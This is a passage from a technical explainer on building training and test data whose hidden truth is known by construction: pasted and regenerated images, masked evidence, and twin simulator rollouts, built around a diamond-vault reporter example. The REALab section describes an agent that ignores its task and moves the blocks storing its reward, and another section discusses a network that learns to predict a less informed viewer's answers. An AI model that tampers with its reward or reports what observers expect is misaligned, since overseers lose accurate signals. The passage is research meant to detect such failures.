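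They also used the pairs to train the model to prefer the original response to the invented one. The model averaged 52.5 across the 11 tests, about the same as the 52.9 it reached with ordinary training. Neither experiment mixed original and edited examples as ordinary training targets, the approach that had worked for movie reviews.

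## Compositing and repainting images

In a photograph, the evidence that decides the answer is usually a region of the picture, rather than a few words as in most of the edited texts. A builder can paste another object over that region, cover it, or have a generative model redraw it. Pasting gives the most control over the label but tends to leave visible seams, while generative editing usually looks better but is harder to control.

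### Cutting an object out and pasting it elsewhere

To paste a glass copy onto a photograph of an empty pedestal, a builder first needs a mask marking the pixels that belong to the copy in its original photograph. They cut along the mask, scale the cutout to fit the pedestal, and blend its edges into the surroundings. Then they record which object they pasted, where it came from, and where they put it.

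Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the bird dataset described earlier, in this way. According to *ExMap* (2024), the birds come from a collection of photographs with pixel-level masks, and the backgrounds show either water (oceans and natural lakes) or forest (bamboo and broadleaf). *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of images in each group.

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
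|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Validation | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 |
| Test | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

About 95 percent of the training birds have the matching background, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Finding 642 good photographs of gulls and mallards in forests would take a long time, but a builder can make as many as they want by pasting.

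The record covers the background as well as the bird, and Sagawa and colleagues used both labels in training. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss on the worst-performing of the four groups instead of the average loss. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0 to 76.9 percent, and to 86.0 percent when they also stopped training before the model fit every training image. Stopping early without the new method lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7 percent, because the model did well on the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

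A composite image carries over any mistakes in the labels of its parts, even when the pasting is perfect. The Waterbirds labels come from sorting species into two lists, and three species on the waterbird list should be landbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025). Some of the backgrounds also show both land and water.

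### Separating the background from the pasting

If a model fails on a waterbird in a forest, the forest may have misled it, or the bird's ragged edges may have made it hard to recognize against any background. To tell these explanations apart, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, and grouped them into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They used a program called GrabCut to separate each object from its surroundings. They then made two composites of each object, one with a background from another photograph of the same class and one with a background from a random class.

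Both sets of composites go through the same cutting and pasting, so rough edges and leftover traces of the original surroundings should be about equally common in each. The main difference between the sets is whether the background suits the object.

One model with ordinary ImageNet training classified 96.2 percent of the original images correctly, 82.3 percent of the same-class composites, and 76.3 percent of the random-class composites. The 6.0-point gap between the two kinds of composite measures the effect of the background's class. Accuracy had already fallen by 13.9 points from the originals to the same-class composites, either because of the pasting itself or because the object no longer matched its particular surroundings. Comparing only the originals with the random-class composites would wrongly attribute the whole 19.9-point drop to unsuitable backgrounds. The gap between the two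 kinds of composite was 6 to 14 points for models with ordinary ImageNet training and 13 to 22 points for models that the researchers trained on the nine classes.

The same comparison would work for the vault. A builder who pastes glass copies onto some pedestals can also cut out some real diamonds and paste them back as a simple sham edit.

The effect is much worse in some cases than on average. For 87.5 percent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a model classify the object as the background's class. A single insect background could make a model classify up to 52 percent of non-insect objects as insects.

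Training on random-class composites greatly reduced this reliance. The new model was 17.3 points more accurate on these composites than a model trained on the original images. On images with no object, it scored about 15 percent, where guessing would give 11 percent, so it was getting little from the backgrounds. It was also less accurate on the original photographs, where backgrounds are a useful clue.

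Removing an object can also leave a clue behind. To make background-only images, the researchers covered the rectangle around each object with black or with a repeated strip of the background. A model trained only on objects against black still got about 23 percent of these images right, probably because the size of the rectangle reveals the size of the object. The researchers chose not to fill the gap with a learned inpainting model, which might have learned to fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect. Such a model, used to remove a diamond from a pedestal, could draw another diamond in its place.

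Another control puts the cutout on a background with no scene. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, and it uses objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to test what a model can recognize from the object alone. If a model fails on these images too, its errors on the composites may come from an unrecognizable cutout rather than an unsuitable background.

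### Making the seams uninformative

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, used composites to train detectors that find particular products, such as one brand of cereal, in photographs of kitchens. They started with 600 photographs of each product from different angles and trained a network to produce the masks. They pasted the products onto photographs of indoor scenes at random positions, sizes and angles, even if that left a cereal box floating in midair. They argued that a detector depends mainly on the area immediately around an object, so only that area needs to look realistic.

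The first detectors did poorly because they had learned to detect the cutout's boundary instead of the product. The researchers tried several ways of blending and tested each detector on real kitchen photographs. The scores below are mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalizes false detections. A perfect score is 100.

| How the researchers made the training images | Score |
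|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Gaussian blur along the edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which smooths edges and varies the lighting | 58.4 |
| A mixture of all three | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with each kind of blending | 73.7 |
| The same, plus pasted objects that the detector should ignore | 76.2 |

None of the blends looked perfect, and the best results came from using several of them on the same scene. The product stays in the same place and only the seam changes, so the seam no longer helps the detector. Pasting in extra objects that aren't products has a similar effect, because a seam then doesn't always mean there is a product to find.

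Surprisingly, Poisson blending did worse than no blending. *DeePaste* (2021) observes that it often hides large parts of the object to get a smooth result. For someone constructing images with a known hidden truth, losing the object is worse than an ugly seam. If the blend fades out the glass copy, the picture will show an empty pedestal but be recorded as showing what looks like a diamond.

*A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) repeated the blending experiment with a different dataset. Pasting without blending again gave the worst results, and combining four methods gave the best. The individual blending methods performed about equally, so the earlier poor result for Poisson blending may depend on the images.

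Composites were most useful alongside real photographs. On the kitchen test, a detector scored 86.3 after training on real photographs, 76.2 after training on composites, and 88.8 after training on both. On a separate dataset of indoor scenes, the scores were 41.9, 36.5 and 51.1, respectively. The composites showed products from angles that the real photographs mostly lacked, which probably explains why they helped more on unfamiliar scenes.

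Local realism may not be enough for a vault builder. A product detector may work even if a cereal box casts no shadow, but a reporter for the vault could learn that a diamond without a shadow is fake.

### Projecting threats into luggage

Airports use composites to test people as well as software. In threat image projection, a computer inserts an X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag while a screener is examining it. The system then notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Because the system records every insertion, it can calculate how many projected threats each screener catches without anyone having to carry a weapon through the checkpoint.

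X-ray images suit this method because a knife only partly hides what is behind it. Each pixel depends on how much radiation gets through everything in its path, so the software can multiply the image of the bag by the image of the knife. If the bag lets through 40 percent of the radiation at some point and the knife lets through 50 percent, 20 percent gets through both. Multiplying avoids the hard boundary of an ordinary cutout, but it ignores scattered radiation, and the software can place a knife where there is no room for one.

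The label is also known by construction only for bags that contain a projected threat. The other bags are nearly always harmless, but that is an assumption about passengers, and the record doesn't establish it.

If only the threats are projections, a detector trained on these images could learn to recognize projection instead of weapons. Projecting harmless objects such as umbrellas into some of the bags would make recognizing projection less useful, as the extra pasted objects did in the kitchen scenes.

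### Covering the evidence

Sometimes a builder wants to know whether a model is looking at the evidence at all. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, created a dataset of about 100,000 images to train vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. For a question such as "What does his shirt say?", there are three versions of the photograph:

- In the intact version, the correct answer is the text on the shirt.
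- In the second version, a mask covers the shirt and the correct answer is "unknown."
- In the third, masks cover irrelevant parts of the picture, so the correct answer is again the text on the shirt.

Without the third version, a model could learn to answer "unknown" whenever it detects a mask.

The researchers automated the masking. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, turns the question into phrases such as "man's shirt." Other programs propose regions of the image, including any that contain text, and a detector scores how well each region matches the phrases. The pipeline treats regions that score above a threshold as evidence and the rest as irrelevant.

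The "unknown" label therefore depends on the detector's accuracy. If the same slogan appears on a poster behind the man and the detector misses it, the question still has an answer and the label is wrong. The researchers acknowledge detector errors as a limitation. The masks could also reveal the answer if those over evidence tend to be larger or more central than those over irrelevant regions, so matching their size and position would be sensible.

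Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning. When the evidence was visible, they rewarded the model for answering correctly and for marking the right region, and penalized "unknown." When a mask covered the evidence, they rewarded "unknown" and penalized any other answer. The penalty was larger if that answer was correct, because the model must have reached it without the evidence.

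To test the result, people marked the evidence in about 1,500 other images by hand. With this evidence covered, the trained model declined to answer 64.1 percent of the time. DeepEyes and GRIT, two earlier models that also refer to regions of an image as they reason, declined 33.1 and 46.1 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the whole image with another, the trained model declined 61.4 percent of the time, DeepEyes 40.3 percent, and GRIT 46.3 percent.

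Vision-language models often answer a question even when the picture no longer supports an answer, probably by relying on what is usually true. The comparison favors the new model because its training rewarded declining to answer, but it still answered in more than a third of the cases.

As with the edited passages, the right label depends on what the builder wants to teach. If the question is about what the picture supports, the correct answer is "unknown". But covering the diamond in a photograph does not remove it from the room, so if the predictor also has a command log showing that nobody touched the diamond, a reporter should answer that it is still there.

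The same is true if a builder pastes a picture of an empty pedestal over a real diamond. The edited image misleadingly shows no diamond, but the label still comes from the original scene.

A mask can also leave enough evidence to answer the question. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for regions whose removal would push an image classifier toward a wrong answer, such as from "goose" to "coot." They filled these regions with blurred or averaged colors and trained the classifier to answer "goose" anyway. They reasoned that people can recognize a swan from its neck or wings even when its head is hidden, so a classifier should learn to do the same. With one model, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 5.7 points. Chen and colleagues kept the label, while Xu and colleagues changed it. The right choice depends on whether the uncovered part of the image is sufficient,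 and a builder who isn't sure can check by asking people to answer from the masked image.

### Redrawing a picture with one change

A generative editor applies the three-step calculation from the pressure plate example to a picture. It encodes the picture into a set of numbers that stand for everything its named attributes don't explain, changes one attribute, and decodes the result into a new picture. A builder might change "diamond present" to "diamond absent" for a photograph of the vault. The lighting, camera noise and scratches on the pedestal should stay the same.

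When a builder asks a model to edit an image, the builder's record contains only the request. If the request was to remove a diamond, the builder has to check that the model did so, and that it didn't change anything else, as it might have. A builder who pastes in a glass copy already knows which object they pasted.

*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro et al., 2023) proposed three checks for use when the true counterfactual picture is unavailable. Let F(x, a, b) be the picture the editor produces from picture x when an attribute changes from a to b.

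- Composition: changing nothing should return the same picture. The error is the distance between x and F(x, a, a).
- Reversibility: making a change and then undoing it should also return the original. The error is the distance between x and F(F(x, a, b), b, a).
- Effectiveness: the change should actually appear. A separate program, often a trained classifier, estimates the attribute in F(x, a, b), and the error is the difference between its estimate and b.

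The distance can be as simple as the average difference between corresponding pixels. Repeating the first two checks several times makes small corruptions easier to see, because they accumulate. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) also suggests comparing the result of making several changes one by one with the result of making them all at once.

An editor can do well on some of these checks and still be useless. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program which always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. It fails only on effectiveness, which is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on another program's output. An editor could also get a classifier to label the pedestal empty by adding a texture that the classifier associates with empty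 pedestals, while leaving the diamond visible.

The checks do not suit every editor either. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out the composition check because composition is not well defined for image generators that use guidance, a technique that strengthens the requested attribute.

An editor could get perfect scores and still produce the wrong counterfactual. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) cites theorems showing that the three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in causal models. An editor that satisfies them exactly is therefore consistent with some causal model, but that model may not match the world.

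In both pressure plate worlds the loaded plate read 67, but the empty plate would have read 7 in one and −7 in the other. An editor for either world would return 67 if it changed nothing, and 67 again if it removed the diamond and then put it back. Both 7 and −7 are plausible readings for an empty plate, so each editor passes all three checks, even though at least one of them is wrong about that night. The error may not matter for a label that records only whether the diamond is there, but it matters if the builder presents the edited reading as what the sensor would have recorded.

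### Edited patients and newly generated ones

Medical researchers use generative editing to correct unbalanced training sets. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) used chest X-rays to test how much a correct causal model helps. They focused on pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. In their model, age affects both effusion and lung volume, and effusion affects lung volume.

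A builder can change an attribute of an image in three ways. The first holds all other attributes fixed. The second also adjusts the others to match the correlations in the data. The third adjusts only the attributes that the change would affect under the causal model. For example, if the builder adds fluid around the lungs in an X-ray, the second method may make the patient look older, because older patients have such fluid more often. The third leaves the patient's age alone but makes the lungs smaller.

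When the researchers changed whether an X-ray showed an effusion, the patient's apparent age was off by an average of 9.7 years with the editor based on correlations and 3.8 years with the one based on a causal model. But the causal editor still had side effects. When the researchers changed lung size, which should not affect effusion, it also changed whether an effusion appeared in about 31 percent of the images, so the original effusion labels would have been wrong for those images.

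Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic images were useful for training. They selected X-rays so that healthy patients were mostly men and patients with effusions were mostly women, in varying proportions. They trained the generative models on these biased sets, then used the models to produce images with the opposite imbalance. Finally, they trained an effusion classifier on the real and synthetic images together and tested it on unbiased data. For each method of handling attributes, they either edited real X-rays or generated new ones.

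The table gives the average AUC across levels of bias and amounts of labeled data. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks patients with an effusion above those without one, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The classifier scored 78.90 without synthetic images.

| | Other attributes fixed | Correlations followed | Causal model followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited X-rays | 79.79 | 81.54 | 81.67 |
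| New X-rays | 80.65 | 82.15 | 82.33 |

On average, editing real patients' X-rays was slightly less useful than generating new ones, and following the causal model was barely better than following correlations. The edited X-rays were more realistic and tended to be more useful when every image had a label. With few labels, the new X-rays were more useful, probably because edits of a few patients' X-rays look rather alike.

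The causal approach also depends on having the right causal model. For images of colored handwritten digits, the researchers had written the true model themselves. When they reversed its arrows, the causal editor did about as badly as the worse of the other two in every comparison.

The most important result for hidden facts comes from the extreme case in which every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. With every image labeled, the classifier's AUC was 50.3 without synthetic images and only 52.7 with edits that followed the causal model. The generative model's training data contained no healthy women and no men with effusions, so it had no examples for learning to tell features of the disease from features of the patient's sex.

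A generative model may be unable to separate what the camera shows from what is true if the two never differ in its training footage, for example if every diamond shown is safe and every empty pedestal means a theft. Pasting one image into another doesn't require existing examples of such exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues could put a gull in a bamboo forest without having a photograph of one there.

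### Choosing between them

| | Pasting | Generative editing |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the label | The builder knows which object they pasted, but has to check that it is still visible after blending | The builder knows what they asked for, and a person or classifier has to confirm that it happened |
| Realism | Seams, wrong shadows and wrong scale are common | Often better, though realistic images can still have the wrong content |
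| Side effects | Limited to the pasted object and the area of blending | Can occur anywhere in the picture |
| What the builder needs | A good mask and a suitable background | A model trained on enough examples to separate the attribute from everything else |

Pasting is usually safer than repainting when a label has to be correct, but the two methods can be combined. *DeePaste* pastes an object and uses inpainting to blend it in, so that the generative model has less influence over what the picture contains.

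A generative model can also help keep several sensors consistent. Buburuzan (2025), in *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation*, built a system that inserts an object from a single photograph into a driving scene at a chosen 3D position. It changes both the camera image and the readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor. If a car were pasted into the camera image alone, the lidar readings would still show an empty road.

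For the vault, a builder could paste the glass copy by hand and let a generative model repaint only its edges and shadow. The builder could then restore every pixel outside that area from the original photograph, so nothing else in the picture would change. Someone would still have to check that the copy was there in the repainted area.

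## Changing a simulator's state in mid-episode

An edited photograph shows one moment, but many hidden facts are about events, such as a theft that happens while the camera is pointing elsewhere. In a simulator, a builder can pause an episode (one run of a simulated task from start to finish), move the diamond, and let the episode continue. The simulator then calculates what follows, including how the light falls and what the pressure plate reads, so there are no pasted edges to blend.

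### Two runs that differ in one change

The builder makes twin rollouts, which are two runs with the same start and the same random draws that differ in only one deliberate change. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the episode up to the moment of the change and save the full state. This includes positions and speeds, but also timers, sensor buffers, the memory of any agent in the scene, and the state of the random-number generator.
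2. Load the saved state twice to make two branches. If two unedited branches don't produce identical logs, the save has missed something.
3. In one branch, write a new value for the hidden variable, such as the diamond's position. In the other, make a sham edit, which runs the same code but leaves the latent fact unchanged.
4. Update everything that depends on the variable, such as the list of occupied squares and the weight on the floor.
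5. Step both branches forward with the same random draws.
6. Write the true state and the observations to separate logs.
7. Take the label from the state log, at the time the question asks about.

The label should not be based on a record that an edit took place, because the object may still end up where it started. If an edit shuffles four objects at random, each has a one in four chance of staying in place. A diamond can also roll back to its pedestal after the builder has moved it.

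Step 5 does not specify what controls the robots. The builder can replay a fixed list of commands, which keeps the branches alike for as long as possible. To learn how an agent reacts to the change, the builder has to let it choose its own actions, and the branches will separate once the agent notices the change.

### A theft in a five-square corridor

In a simple example, a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with a diamond on square 1 and a trapdoor under every square. A patrol robot films its own square and the ones next to it. When it tries to move, its wheels slip one time in five and it stays where it is. The observer gets the video, while the predictor gets the video and a log of which trapdoors have opened. The latent fact is whether the diamond is still in the corridor.

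At time 2, when the robot is on square 4 and cannot see square 1 or square 2, the builder forks the run into two branches. In one, trapdoor 1 opens and closes, and the diamond falls out. In the other, the sham edit, trapdoor 2 opens and closes under an empty square.

```
run the corridor to time 2
saved = copy of the full state

for trapdoor in [2, 1]:               # 2 is the sham edit, 1 is the theft
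    world = copy of saved
    world.open_and_close(trapdoor)    # anything on that square falls out
    world.update_derived_values()     # occupied squares, floor weight, caches
    trapdoor_log[trapdoor].add(time 2, trapdoor)

    for time in [2, 3, 4, 5]:
        video[trapdoor].add(time, world.camera_view())
        states[trapdoor].add(time, world.diamond_square)
        if time < 5:
            slip = random_number(seed, "wheel slip", time)
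            world.step(command[time], slip)

label = "yes" where the state log has the diamond in the corridor, else "no"
```

The robot's commands are to go right three times and then left twice. On the third command, its wheels slip.

| Time | Robot's square | Video, sham edit | Diamond, sham edit | Label, sham edit | Video, theft | Diamond, theft | Label, theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
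| 0 | 2 | Diamond | Square 1 | Yes | Diamond | Square 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | Bare floor | Square 1 | Yes | Bare floor | Square 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | Bare floor | Square 1 | Yes | Bare floor | Gone | **No** |
| 3 | 4 | Bare floor | Square 1 | Yes | Bare floor | Gone | **No** |
| 4 | 3 | Bare floor | Square 1 | Yes | Bare floor | Gone | **No** |
| 5 | 2 | Diamond | Square 1 | Yes | Bare floor | Gone | No |

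From time 2 to time 4, the two videos are identical. An observer who last saw the diamond on square 1 would say it is still there, which is wrong in the theft branch. At time 5, the camera reaches square 1 again and the case stops being divergent. The three divergent time steps all come from one theft, so the builder should not count them as three independent tests.

### Why sharing a seed is not enough

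A typical random-number generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting number called a seed. Two branches with the same seed get the same sequence, but the same event doesn't always get the same number in both.

Suppose the next two numbers are 0.13 and 0.71, and the wheels slip if their number is below 0.2. After the sham edit, the wheels get 0.13 and slip. After the theft, the simulator might use 0.13 to decide which way the falling diamond bounces, which leaves 0.71 for the wheels. The robot then rolls to square 5 and films a different part of the corridor, although the theft has nothing to do with its wheels.

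*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations, using the example of a vaccine that does nothing. The simulator still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, and this shifts every later draw. People then meet, infect each other and recover differently, so the vaccine seems to have had an effect.

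Giving each type of event its own sequence helps only partly, because an extra event of one type still shifts all later events of that type. Buffalo and colleagues instead calculate each number from the seed and a label for the event, as the pseudocode does with "wheel slip" and the time. The wheels at time 2 then get the same number whatever else has happened. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) likewise matches the draw for every decision by every agent at every time step. Events that happen in only one branch, such as the diamond's bounce, need their own labels and have no counterpart to match.

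The useless vaccine can also test whether the random draws in the two branches are aligned. If an edit adds draws but changes nothing else, the branches should match, and any difference means that the draws are misaligned. Buffalo and colleagues point out that identical results do not prove alignment, since a misalignment may not have affected anything yet.

### Three ways to keep the change out of the video

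The trapdoor opens where the robot isn't looking. A builder could also keep taking the video from the unedited branch, or delay the camera feed so that it shows earlier frames.

| Method | Is the resulting world physically possible? | Is the diamond there now? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change out of view | Yes, if something in the simulated world could have moved the diamond in the time available | No |
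| Render from the unedited branch | Only if the simulated world contains something that fakes the video, such as a hacked camera | No |
| Delay the camera | Yes, because real video systems have delays | No, although it was there when the camera took the frame |

Changes out of view are the most natural, but writing a new position directly into the simulator's state moves the diamond there instantly. Using a hand, a robot arm or a trapdoor gives the change a cause and gives the builder something to record in the predictor's log.

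Rendering from the unedited branch works even when the camera points straight at the diamond, but other sensors can contradict the video. If a robot arm reaches for the diamond, the video will show the arm gripping it while the arm's force sensor registers nothing. If the predictor gets only the video, the case also fails the knowability condition, because the two branches give the predictor the same input with opposite labels. The predictor needs some record of how the camera came to show false footage.

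With a three-second camera delay, the video keeps showing the diamond for three seconds after the theft and then catches up. Whether the video matches the true state depends on when the question is asked, so the builder has to store a time with every label. The builder also has to delay the camera in both branches, or a reporter could learn that delayed video means theft. Splicing finished recordings can produce a similar mismatch without a simulator.

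### The Sally-Anne test in a maze

Psychologists made hidden changes long before machine learning researchers did. In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a toy in a basket and leave the room. Anne moves the toy to a box while Sally is away, and then Sally comes back. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, list the three questions that experimenters ask:

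- Where will Sally look for the toy? (The basket.)
- Where is it really? (The box.)
- Where was it at first? (The basket.)

Children begin to understand false beliefs at about three or four and do so reliably at five or six. The second question matters because a child who always says "basket" would get the other two right. In the vault, the human simulator gives Sally's answer, and the direct translator should give the answer to the second question.

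Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a version of this test for neural networks. Their agents moved around mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, each with four colored objects, a subgoal and up to six walls. An agent earned one point for reaching the subgoal and another for then touching its preferred object, such as the blue one. Touching any colored object ended the episode, so an agent that touched the wrong one could not earn the second point. The agents could see only two squares in each direction and had to remember what they had passed.

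When an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10 percent chance that the four objects would instantly swap places at random. The agent often changed its next move if the swap happened in view, but not if it happened out of view, because then nothing it could see had changed. After an unseen swap, it headed for where the object had been and corrected its course later. The agents had learned to do this because swaps also occurred during their training.

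A second network, the observer, learned to predict what the agents would do. It received four past episodes of an agent's behavior and the current episode so far. Unlike the agent, it saw the whole maze, including any swap. The researchers trained it on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

"Machine Theory of Mind" describes a version of the Sally-Anne test in which agents were forced to walk past a blue object to a subgoal at varying distances from it. The experiment measured how much swapping the object's location reduced an agent's probability of turning back toward the place where it had seen the object. The probability fell sharply if that place was within two squares of the agent, and did not change if it was farther away. The observer predicted this pattern, although its input showed that the object had moved.

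The researchers then checked that the result did not depend on paths they had designed. They let agents find the subgoal in randomly generated mazes and kept the episodes in which the agent had already seen its preferred object. They compared how each episode continued from that moment with and without a swap. The observer again predicted that nearby swaps would affect the agent more than distant ones, and that agents would eventually correct their mistakes. But it had not learned exactly where an agent's vision ended, and it overestimated the effect of swaps the agent could not see. When the researchers trained it on agents with different ranges of vision, it inferred from past behavior how far each one could see.

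They also trained an observer on episodes without swaps, and its predictions followed the same pattern. The agents were the same, so they still accounted for possible swaps, but the observer had never seen one. Ordinary episodes may have been enough because they already show agents ignoring objects they haven't seen.

This result is a warning for anyone training a reporter, because the observer learned a skill that a human simulator needs. The observer had full information, yet it learned to predict the behavior of a less informed agent, even in divergent cases that its training had not included. The result does not show that a network would use this skill rather than report the truth when asked for it, because the researchers trained the observer only to predict the agents.

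Mao and colleagues repeat a criticism by Julian Jara-Ettinger that the observer needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labeled demonstrations a day. This is a good reason to doubt that children learn like the observer, but a builder with a simulator can easily produce millions of episodes.

### Comparing what an agent believes with what is true

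Behavior reveals a belief only if the agent acts on it, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also had agents report where each object was. They added an output that gave a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being absent, and trained it on the true positions. This training taught agents to give their best guess, so those with a narrow view reported false positions after swaps they couldn't see. The output didn't affect what the agents did. The researchers doubt the method would scale in this form, because it requires direct access to the agents' beliefs and a separate prediction for every fact of interest.

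A language model can describe its beliefs in words. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects, through either text descriptions or images. At each step, the model wrote a map with the position and direction of every object it had seen, and the researchers compared the map with the true layout.

After the first exploration, the researchers secretly moved or turned some of the objects. The model then explored again and had to report what had changed. Models often kept an object's old coordinates even after seeing it in its new place, which the researchers call belief inertia. This error was much worse with images than with text.

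Until the model sees the moved object again, the old coordinates are its best guess, and keeping them is not a failure. The builder therefore has to log when the new position first comes into view.

A twin without the move is also important because the models' maps were often wrong even in unchanged rooms. There, the final maps of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two models from late 2025, scored 80.0 and 81.4 out of 100 with text but only 32.2 and 52.1 with images. Some errors came from models overwriting positions they had earlier got right. If a model misplaces a chair that has moved, only the twin can show whether it would have misplaced the chair anyway.

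### Letting an agent do the tampering

In the corridor example, the builder creates the gap between appearance and truth by opening the trapdoor. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator in which the agent can create this gap itself. In most simulated tasks, the agent receives its reward through a channel it cannot affect. In REALab, the reward is stored in the position of two blocks in the room, which the agent can push or carry.

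The distance between a base block and an offset block gives the reward. Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the true reward is 1, so the simulator puts the offset block at position 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 6, it reads a reward of 6 until the simulator next writes a reward and moves the offset block to the correct position. If the agent instead drags the base block to position −5, the simulator still places the offset block relative to the base block's old position. A true reward of 1 then reads as 1 − (−5) = 6, and every later reading is also 5 too high. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes the same difference between corrupting one reading and corrupting all the later ones.

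REALab also calculates the true reward from the simulator's state, but uses it only to evaluate the agent, which never sees this reward. The builder can compare each value the simulator wrote with the value the agent read. Any difference is corruption, so the builder can label corruption by recording these differences.

In one task, the agent collects apples worth 1 point each and can unlock a room with apples worth 10. Kumar and colleagues describe how three kinds of agent behaved:

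- An agent trained to maximize the reward it read went straight to the blocks, carried them around, and ignored the apples.
- An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator, whose actions the blocks encoded, collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent that chose each action according to advice stored in the blocks collected apples until it came close to a block, then picked it up and carried it.

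The agent moves the blocks through ordinary simulated physics, so all of these worlds are possible under the simulator's rules. However, the builder does not control when divergent cases occur or how many there are.

The record also doesn't show whether the agent tampered on purpose, so that remains a judgment even though the reading is known by construction to be wrong. An agent might knock a block over while exploring, and Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to distinguish this from deliberate tampering. They recommend comparing both the amount of corruption and the true reward with those of a baseline agent.

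### Videos of impossible events

If a builder moves an object behind a screen and nothing in the scene could have moved it, the builder has created an impossible event like those in the original IntPhys benchmark. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, describe scenes that begin with one or two objects. A screen rises to hide them, then comes down to reveal one or two objects. The four combinations make two possible videos and two impossible ones. The possible pair and the impossible pair contain exactly the same frames, so a viewer can't tell from any single frame whether a video is possible.

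In some scenes, a second change reverses the first. An object might appear and then vanish again, so the beginning and end of the video match and only the middle is impossible.

These benchmarks test judgments about whether an event could have happened, which is different from testing knowledge of a latent fact. If two objects go behind the screen and one comes out, the video shows an impossible event, but the question of how many objects the scene now contains still has a correct answer.

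Current video models track hidden objects poorly. On IntPhys 2, where objects also disappear from view because the camera moves, Bordes and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were right 96.4 percent of the time. The best model, Meta's video predictor V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An earlier version of V-JEPA had scored 98.3 percent on the original IntPhys but only 53.8 percent on IntPhys 2.

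The usual test for a predictor is whether its prediction errors are larger on the impossible video of a pair than on the possible one. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, asked whether the extra error occurs at the place and time of the impossible event. They trained a V-JEPA model on video from cameras that young children wore on their heads, then tested an early version of it on 150 pairs.

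| | Right at the event itself | Wrong at the event itself |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole video | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole video | 24 | 60 |

The two measures disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7 percent. In 19 of them, the model passed because of errors elsewhere in the video. This early version did slightly worse than guessing by either measure. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89 percent of pairs, including pairs on which both were wrong.

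Xu and Cai located the event by finding the first frame in which the objects' outlines differed between the two videos. A builder with twin rollouts can get that frame directly from the state logs and score a predictor only where the two worlds differ.

Researchers have also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activity of video models to test whether it distinguishes possible from impossible videos. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), a probe on V-JEPA 2 classified IntPhys 2 videos correctly about 58 percent of the time. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on several models scored roughly 55 to 68 percent. A control probe in the same paper, trained on the compressed video that some of the models take as input, did no better than chance, so the weak signal in those models was not simply carried over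 from their input.

Scores this low would make these models poor predictors for a vault reporter, at least for objects behind a screen.

### How a simulator gives the answer away

A simulator produces more than pictures, and several of its other outputs can depend on the hidden fact:

- Rewards: if an agent earns a point for every second that the diamond is safe, the points stop at the moment of the theft. The builder can keep the true reward in the state log, as REALab does.
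- Episode endings: some simulators stop when a task has failed. If a theft ends the run, a short video means a theft, so both branches should run for a fixed number of steps.
- Object identifiers: a simulator usually numbers its objects, and a glass copy made after the fork will have a new number. In IntPhys, the outlines that accompany each frame have numbers too, but Riochet and colleagues shuffle them from frame to frame so that a model can't use them to follow an object.
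- Available actions: in the rooms that Zhang and colleagues built, a model can walk only to an object it can currently see. If a builder renders the video from the unedited branch but takes the list of allowed actions from the edited one, "go to the diamond" will be missing from the list.
- Stale caches: simulators store the results of earlier calculations to save time. After a direct edit, the diamond may be gone while its shadow remains, or the robot arm may bump into empty air.
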